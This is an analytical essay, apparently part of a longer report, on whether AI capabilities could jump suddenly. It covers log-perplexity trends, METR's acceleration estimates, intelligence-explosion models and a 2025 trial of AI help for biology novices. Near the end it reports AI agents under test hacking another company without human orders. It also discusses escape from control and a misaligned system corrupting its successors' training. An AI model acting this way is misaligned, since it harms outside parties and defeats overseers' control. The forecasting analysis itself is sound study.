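Sempere guessed from the history of technology that AI had a 30% chance of a large, robust discontinuity at some point, but he said that he had not reached the figure in a principled way. Nuclear weapons show why estimates based on history are so unreliable. Nobody could have predicted their power from a thousand years of records for chemical explosives, but physicists could calculate it from theory. In 1940, five years before anyone set off a nuclear bomb, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a five-kilogram uranium bomb could release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite. Nobody has a theory of intelligence that would allow a similar calculation for an untried way of building AI.

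## Measurements of whether progress has recently jumped

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published scores for how well each generation of its models predicts text outside its training data. The scores improved slowly for about three years, then several times faster from early 2026. Other measures of AI ability also show faster progress, but the change starts at different times and is closer to a doubling. This difference matters because a doubled pace would halve the warning interval, while a large enough jump could skip it.

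### What OpenAI measured

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a network to predict a very large body of data. Log-perplexity, which researchers also call pretraining loss, is a score for that process. Testers take a text the model has not seen and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains. For a text of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

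log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 90%, 50%, 20% and 30%. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69, 1.61 and 1.20, which average 0.90. A better model gives the same tokens 90%, 60%, 30% and 30%, for an average of 0.76. The two averages are close to the scores of GPT-4 and of an OpenAI model that began producing major results in mathematics, respectively.

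The scores in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each score into a typical probability (the geometric mean, *e* to the power of minus that score).

| Point in OpenAI's series | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
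| Model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These small differences in log-perplexity compound over a long text. A model whose log-perplexity is 0.01 lower than another's gives a 1,000-token program a probability about 22,000 times as high (*e*¹⁰).

The score covers only pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to OpenAI's suggestion that companies use the score to set limits on development. Letting a model reason before it answers does not lower its log-perplexity either. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which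 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

### The break in February 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's series two days after its release. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The lines met at a breakpoint in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excluded an unreleased internal model. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work.

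The choice of trend line greatly changes the forecast. A model at 0.76 would have to fall another 0.06 to 0.08 to reach the range where OpenAI expects new abilities, which would take five or six months at the recent rate or about three years at the earlier one.

However, the earlier rate fits the oldest scores badly. The score dropped by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI released the two models between three and a half months and a year apart, depending on which version of GPT-3.5 is counted, so the score was falling by 0.08 to 0.27 a year. That is roughly 4 to 12 times METR's fitted rate for the period, 0.022 a year. At METR's rate, the drop would have taken more than three and a half years, nearly the whole time from GPT-3.5 to the break.

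METR's early line is therefore an average of a steep fall and a long flat stretch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large and expensive model from early 2025, which scored about the same as the later GPT-5.5. Part of the 2026 fall thus brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached with GPT-4.5. The recent rate of 0.156 a year also lies within the range for the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Two rounded scores are weak evidence, but they suggest the break was at least partly a recovery from a stall.

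gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for such a recovery. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have trained several larger models in quick succession on computing power it had not been using. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, and gw counts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which leaves enough time. gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but thinks METR should have included it among its explanations.

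Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, provides a partial test of gw's account. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This supports gw's account, since a company that had not stalled should have a smaller recovery. But a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain any speed-up at Anthropic, so something else probably contributed too. The two companies tested their models on different data, so their losses cannot be compared directly.

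The measurements could also be wrong. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published scores may not correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which could have hidden some progress in 2024 but would not create a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord raises a more serious concern: newer models may do well partly because they train on more code and OpenAI tested them on code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, and found that their scores on the three were strongly correlated. That makes Ord's explanation less likely, but OpenAI admits that its sample was small.

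The most useful missing number is the amount of computation used to train each model, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with that on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models used far more than their predecessors, the break mostly reflects the extra computation. If they used about the same amount, OpenAI has found much better methods, and a paradigm change becomes a more plausible explanation.

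### Indices of ability

Tests of ability don't show a similar break in February 2026, which suggests that better prediction doesn't automatically mean greater ability. In a research note of 5 December, METR reported no matching change in either its own capability index or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 37 tests into a single score, as Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

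METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning. Progress in that skill can raise test scores even when log-perplexity hardly changes, and METR thinks the balance between the skill and log-perplexity as sources of progress has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. Better reasoning could have kept ability rising from 2023 to late 2025 while pretraining did not improve, and pretraining could have then contributed some of the gains in 2026. If so, a smooth index might hide two changes in the source of progress. METR warns that it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

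Ivanov's work gives some idea of how much progress log-perplexity misses. Ivanov used log-perplexity and release date to predict the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same log-perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. That is about half (between 35% and 75%) of the overall pace of the best open-weight models, which improved by 13.3 points a year. The leading companies' closed models may behave differently.

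The ECI does have an earlier break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, including the ECI, the best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI cautions that the three faster measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

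A later speed-up at Anthropic has attracted more attention. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks until late October 2026, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. They used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that scores have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was only 1.4.

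Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guesses that most of the acceleration came from AI's help with research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that the estimate could be too high because Anthropic's models may have become too closely fitted to the tests, or because the company's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the case.

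The shape of Anthropic's acceleration is also disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single step up when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of larger models, with no other change in pace. The unreleased models make the single-step reading hard to maintain, because they kept improving quickly afterwards. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fit the data quite well. In this version, some of the gain came at once from a bigger model, and the lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's headline figure.

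The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a short online post, doubts that anything new happened. When the ECI is split by company, OpenAI's pace roughly doubled once, in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled once, in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. This is a good objection to treating the two speedups as a series of repeated doublings. It is less convincing as a complete explanation, since METR saw internal evidence that the public has not seen and still attributed most of the speedup to AI-assisted research.

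Taken at face value, METR's figure of 1.9 means that one year brought nearly two years of progress at the old rate. That puts progress about a year ahead of trend, well short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. If everything relevant to the two thresholds sped up equally, a warning interval of three years would shrink to about 19 months, or to about 26 months using the figure of 1.4 for all developers.

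### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) uses 228 tasks. Early versions of GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes, with a plausible range from under 3 hours to over 12.

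The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of this apparent acceleration may come from the scale itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so their horizons would have grown quickly in those years even if the underlying progress had been steady.

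METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are another weak point, because people had completed and timed only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in these times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, unless METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

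METR is also running out of difficult tasks, and in January it already had relatively few that the newest models could not do. If the time horizon grew for another year from Opus 4.5's level, it would reach about 19 hours at the slowest of METR's three growth rates and about 90 hours at the fastest. To distinguish between these, METR would need many tasks that take people several days or weeks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A sudden jump in the ability to work independently for long periods, one of the abilities that matter most for loss of control, could therefore be hard to detect with this measure.

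### What better algorithms have consisted of

Whether a new method could cause a larger jump depends partly on where past gains came from. Byrnes based much of his account of algorithmic progress on 2025 experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who removed innovations from small models and also trained transformers and older, word-by-word networks at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2023, the team could account for a 6,930-fold gain out of an estimated 22,000-fold, with most of the 6,930-fold gain coming from the transformer.

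A single discovery can look like years of steady research if its advantage grows with scale. Suppose a new design needs half as much computation as the old one in an experiment of 10¹⁸ operations, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. At 10²⁵ operations, it will be 256 times as efficient as the old one. Measurements of the best systems would show efficiency gains year after year as companies built larger clusters, even if nobody had invented anything else.

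Measured progress is much slower in experiments at a fixed, small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public training data from each of those years. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations, about one two-millionth of the computation used for GPT-4.

Over the six years, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient overall. Epoch AI's estimate that the required computation halves every eight months would imply a gain of about 512 times over the same period. Advantages that appear only in larger training runs could explain much of the difference, but Patel and Han also used different tests and could not include companies' secret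 methods.

These results support Byrnes's claim that the core learning algorithm has improved only modestly since the transformer. They also limit what we can infer from the overall trend about a new paradigm like the one Byrnes imagines, which would not rely on human data. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that if much algorithmic progress depends on scale, it may slow when training runs stop growing.

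A breakthrough could also be harder to notice if its benefits depend on scale. In a small experiment, the design in the example would look like a useful twofold saving, much as the transformer first looked like a modest improvement in translation. A company with a huge cluster could discover the design's full value in one training run.

### How smooth loss can hide sudden abilities

A model can gain an ability quickly even while its log-perplexity falls steadily. Suppose one token in every 1,000 depends on a particular skill, and training raises the probability the model gives those tokens from 1% to 90%. The model has gone from very bad to good at that skill, but its log-perplexity has fallen by only 0.0045, for example from 0.7600 to 0.7555, which is too little to notice on OpenAI's chart.

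*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, listed dozens of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked, and that could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, argued that such abilities usually seemed to appear suddenly because of how they were scored. For example, if a sum has a five-digit answer and only a perfect answer counts, a model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will score about 3%. At 80% per digit it will score 33%, and at 95% it will score 77%. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit, the models' arithmetic improved smoothly with size.

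Partial credit can therefore help developers predict an ability before it appears. The danger can still arrive suddenly, because an attack that is almost right usually fails. A strict score, which counts only fully correct answers, is often a better measure of what people can do with a model or what it can do alone.

Later work suggests that scoring is not the whole explanation. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on several tests models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with more gradual scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues found that chance also plays a role. They trained the same small networks repeatedly from different random starting points, and only some runs learned a given skill. The probability of learning it rose smoothly with size, but performance could appear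 to jump in a series with only one run at each size. Companies can rarely afford to repeat their largest training runs, so they may not know whether a model gained a new ability as expected for its size or by luck.

OpenAI's series applies the idea of loss thresholds to the most capable models. It places major mathematical results at a loss of about 0.76, and OpenAI expects more new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. But models with about the same loss can have very different abilities, as GPT-4o and o3 did. Reinforcement learning after pretraining may determine which abilities appear. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI also does not indicate whether the new abilities it expects would mainly help attackers or mainly help an AI system act alone.

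## Whether AI-run research would produce the breakthroughs

METR's guess that AI's help with research caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic suggests that AI progress could start to speed itself up. If AI systems ran the research, they might find methods within months that people would have needed years to find. Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and colleagues examine this possibility in a September 2026 paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They think it could happen, and calculate that AI progress might become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. However, the calculation doesn't account for any shortage of computing power, and a simple correction for that shortage is enough to remove the explosion from the result.

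### The feedback loop

As AI systems take over more research tasks, they in effect enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it again. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

AI could supply a very large research workforce. By one estimate, OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and a model writes about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person a working day. That is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million if the number of tokens per task is off by a factor of ten. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that OpenAI would use all of this capacity for research, and that AI as good as top researchers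 would cost no more to run than today's models.

More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because they find the easy ideas first, duplicate one another's work and have to solve some problems in sequence. Whether the feedback loop of AI improving AI speeds up or slows down depends on whether the research workforce grows fast enough to make up for this.

### The mathematics of acceleration

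Chan and colleagues use a common equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labor. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra labor speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

Once AI does all the research, labor grows in proportion to software quality, so E = kA for some constant k. For example, if better software halves the cost of running an AI researcher, a company can run twice as many on the same chips. Putting kA in place of E and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software quality, with c as another constant:

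(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

Researchers call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, the exponent is positive, so each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, so progress slows but never quite stops.

The main estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Ho and Whitfill wrote for Epoch AI in 2025. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and compared its growth with the estimated rate of software improvement. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest.

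Averaged across the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The difference of 0.39 means that each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31 (2^0.39), so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues start from recent estimates that better software doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, the time needed is

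4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would by then take about five weeks.

### How far to trust the 17 months

The value of r is very uncertain. The 90% range for language models, 1.1 to 3.2, starts just above the critical value of 1, but the ranges for the other two subfields, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, include it. Ho and Whitfill note that counting papers also misses ideas from elsewhere, such as residual connections, a component of the transformer that owes a lot to work in computer vision. They suspect that a fuller count of research effort would raise r. Chan and colleagues point out a bias in the other direction. Some past gains depended on larger training runs, so r may be lower when computation grows slowly.

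The timing is less certain still, because it depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. If both exponents were halved, r would be the same but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. Ho and Whitfill admit that there is too little data to estimate the exponents separately. They call earlier estimates of λ above 1 unrealistic, since doubling the number of researchers would then more than double the pace of progress, yet their own estimates average 1.40. The timing also depends on the starting pace. With Epoch AI's older figure of eight months per doubling, the speed-up would take about two and a half years.

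The equation also cannot hold for long. If each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would occur within about 19 months, two months after the tenfold point. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and note that economists have tested such equations only on growth of a few percent a year.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of outcomes. It estimates about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. The paper adds little independent support, because Forethought's Tom Davidson also contributed to the September paper.

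### Would there be enough computation?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and millions of AI researchers would have to share them. Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's budget that computation makes up about two-thirds of research spending. In a simple model where progress depends on both labor and computation, and the supply of chips stays fixed, this cuts r to a third of its value, which puts all the central estimates below 1. The table shows the effect of this correction if the first doubling takes 4.5 months in every case.

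| Case | r | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate, no shortage of computation | 1.39 | 1.5 months | 2 weeks |
| Break-even | 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Average estimate, fixed supply of chips | 0.46 | 20 months | 7.6 years |

A burst of progress is possible even if r is low. Suppose λ and β are both 1, chips count for two-thirds, and automation suddenly gives a company 1,000 times as much research labor. The pace of progress would jump tenfold (the cube root of 1,000) and then decline. The first five doublings would take about nine months instead of almost two years, after which progress would be back at its old pace. This might not count as an explosion, but it could still use up much of a short warning interval.

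The size of any burst of progress depends on how well labor can replace computation. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a formula in which labor and computation can only partly replace each other. Under one plausible setting of the formula, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold.

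Existing data do not settle which formula is right. In 2025 Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that labor could readily replace computation if small experiments were informative enough, but hardly at all if experiments had to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues accept that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in this way, but they think AI might find better ways to predict large-scale results from small tests.

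An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are already scarce. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), new security rules in August restricted where researchers could run the company's Astra model, and the computation used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Other models used about 85% of the freed computation, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

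### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace. A shortage would matter more if better data has contributed more than better model designs, as Patel and Han found at small scale. Reinforcement learning partly avoids the problem in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a model's own attempts. It also suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change some code, run it and see whether a model improves.

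Tasks that AI cannot do might limit how fast research can go. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could never become more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI did the rest. Davidson and colleagues showed in 2026 that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in theory overcome these bottlenecks. But nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they would slow research down.

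There is less evidence about long training runs than about the other limits. A large run can take three months or more, but in the projection that reaches a tenfold pace, the ninth doubling takes only two weeks. Companies would therefore have to improve models without retraining them from scratch, or make training much faster. Chan and colleagues consider both possible but do not know how far either could go. The projection depends on these two methods more than its 17-month total suggests.

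### Experiments in the physical world

Many technologies that a very capable AI might try to develop would need laboratory work. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that intelligence helps a researcher choose what to test but does not make cells grow or materials react faster.

Suppose one idea in ten is promising. A perfect researcher always picks a promising one, while an ordinary researcher recognises one a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random. The ordinary researcher succeeds in 19% of tests (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), so the perfect researcher is about five times as fast. If promising ideas were extremely rare, the advantage would approach ten times but never exceed it. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect researcher needed 902 units of time to finish with physical tests, compared with 9.4 with digital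 tests, which took a hundredth as long.

The ceiling follows largely from Luuk's assumptions that simulated researchers run one test at a time and that greater intelligence does not help them invent a quicker test or replace it with a calculation. Some waiting would remain even without these assumptions, but Luuk accepts that this limit is much weaker in purely digital fields, and AI research is mostly digital. Physical experiments would therefore do little to slow the AI research loop. They would mainly delay what a superhuman AI could do afterwards, such as inventing new weapons or manufacturing methods, so they would offer little protection against an AI that could seize control through existing computers.

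### How much research AI does now

AI already does a lot of the work at leading companies, but people still direct most of it. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026.

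By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day they worked themselves. Before June, the agents had done less work in total than the staff. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

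Success rates are a better measure of research than hours of agent work, since an agent can spend hours on something useless. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives OpenAI's figures for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Agents completed 23% of them unaided in March and 46% in October. Over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the six months to July involved at least one human intervention.

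The two companies' figures show a rapid change in who does the routine work but much less change in who decides what to work on. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the agents' output at OpenAI, where people set priorities, judge results and choose which ideas to scale up. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

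### Faster progress or a new paradigm?

Automated research could improve existing methods much faster without ever finding a replacement for them. Estimates of r are little help in judging the chance of a replacement, because they average over years in which most progress came from improving neural networks that researchers already had.

The best evidence of AI's research ability concerns known methods. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) points to progress in replicating published results, combining machine-learning techniques and making AI systems run more efficiently. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with its own ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. AI has also beaten human experts on one AI safety research problem. In some settings, it is better than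 experts at predicting which research ideas will work. Of these abilities, this is the closest to the judgement needed to find a new paradigm.

In the November essay that published OpenAI's log-perplexity scores, Pachocki said that the mathematics results might conceivably be followed by a "similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" in AI research as soon as 2027. He based this on the mathematics results and the likelihood that deep learning contains many useful undiscovered techniques. The Chinese report *OpenAI首席科学家罕见预警！AI预训练大爆发在即，人类必须设立停止点* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that OpenAI's internal models already suggest approaches its researchers had not considered and help them turn vague ideas into workable plans. 虎嗅网 reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has contributed to insights about pretraining.

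These grounds make the forecast credible, but the comparison with mathematics is imperfect. OpenAI's model failed on more than 90% of the problems it tried, which was tolerable because each attempt took few resources and proofs are comparatively easy to check. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with complete computer-checkable proofs. A new pretraining idea, however, may look good in a small experiment and fail in a large one. If nine out of ten ideas failed at full scale, the failures would use up months and enormous amounts of computation.

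Many rapid advances in pretraining would also not necessarily amount to a paradigm change, since pretraining is already the main source of the models' abilities. An earlier essay, Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026), described new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling", which tend to be made by whoever has the most computation. If he is right, the next paradigm would most likely come from a company with automated researchers and huge clusters of chips. But if Byrnes is right that it will come from an unfashionable method, most of those researchers might be working on the wrong methods.

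How companies reward automated researchers could make this worse. Pachocki observes that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others. An agent rewarded for raising a model's test scores would probably abandon a method whose early versions scored badly, even if the finished version would surpass everything else. People make the same mistake, but some persist for years with an idea their colleagues ignore.

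However, AI could help a new paradigm arrive sooner even if a human thinks of it. A researcher with an unusual idea could have agents build and test twenty versions of it in a week, where previously there might have been time for one. Companies already have most of the tools for this, and it seems more likely in the next year or two than an AI conceiving and developing a new paradigm alone. There is no public example of an AI doing that.

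Outsiders might not notice a new paradigm for some time. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's first convincing results on reasoning models came in mid-2023, more than a year before the company announced o1. If a new paradigm stayed secret for that long, AI-assisted research could advance it much further.

### What faster research would do to the warning interval

Suppose that the warning interval would last three years at today's pace, or eight doublings of software quality at 4.5 months each. If AI fully took over research just as it crossed the misuse threshold, and nothing limited the feedback loop, those doublings would take about 17 months. If AI had taken over research a year earlier, progress would already be more than twice as fast when the interval began, and the interval would last about six months. Its length therefore depends heavily on whether AI can automate its own development before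 or after it becomes useful to attackers.

Automated research could also affect which danger becomes possible first. It would probably improve programming, hacking and AI research before laboratory biology, because feedback is faster in digital work. Cyberattacks would become easier, but an AI might also gain many of the skills it needed to escape control before it could reliably guide a novice through growing a virus. Attackers' delay in getting new models would also matter more. If research moved ten times faster than it does today, an attacker using a model six months behind the leader's would be missing five years of progress at today's pace. That could make loss of control possible first, although older models would probably have made disruptive misuse possible by then.

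Human supervision might weaken at the same time. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them, and that a misaligned system could corrupt the training of its successors. AI could also speed up safety research. It might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it became superhuman in general, which would give people more time. Pachocki, one of Chan's co-authors, sees AI-assisted safety work as a main reason to automate research, but says that progress in alignment may not keep up.

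Even if AI helped defenders as much as attackers, some defences would arrive later than the threats. In cybersecurity, AI can find and fix flaws about as fast as it can exploit them, although organisations still take time to install the fixes. The delay is longer in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make, distribute and administer every dose of a vaccine. If the warning interval shrank from years to months, people could still fix a lot of software, but they would need to have built the vaccine factories already.

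## Tests and incidents: how close each danger is in 2026

Evidence from 2026 suggests that disruptive cyberattacks using AI are close or already possible, while AI probably could not yet cause catastrophic loss of control. The evidence on biological attacks is much less clear. Also in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked another company, though no human had ordered them to. Experiments and incidents like these show what AI did in particular circumstances. How much more it could do has to be inferred, often by people who work for the company that built the system.

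### A laboratory trial with novices

The best public test of biological misuse took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

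The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

AI may still have made a difference despite this result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. But so few people succeeded in either group that a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

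Less demanding measures mostly favoured AI. In the AI group, 69% of people kept cells growing, against 55% of the internet group, and the AI group got there about six days sooner on average. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them a larger share of the AI group succeeded. After pooling the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. Anthropic has suggested that its mid-2025 models might double or triple a person's chance of success in some tasks. A doubling fits the trial, while a tripling looks too high for a typical task but could still be right for a few.

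Some obstacles came from the models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not tell. Others had more to do with the nature of laboratory work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some skills are easier to show than to describe. People in the AI group also lost some confidence in the models between the second week and the eighth, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

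The trial is therefore decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues point out that newer tools built for biology make fewer of the kind of errors that held their participants back, and they warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. They also did not test people with some training, who could recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. On the other hand, the trial provided a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to set up and obtain.

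### Anthropic's biology thresholds

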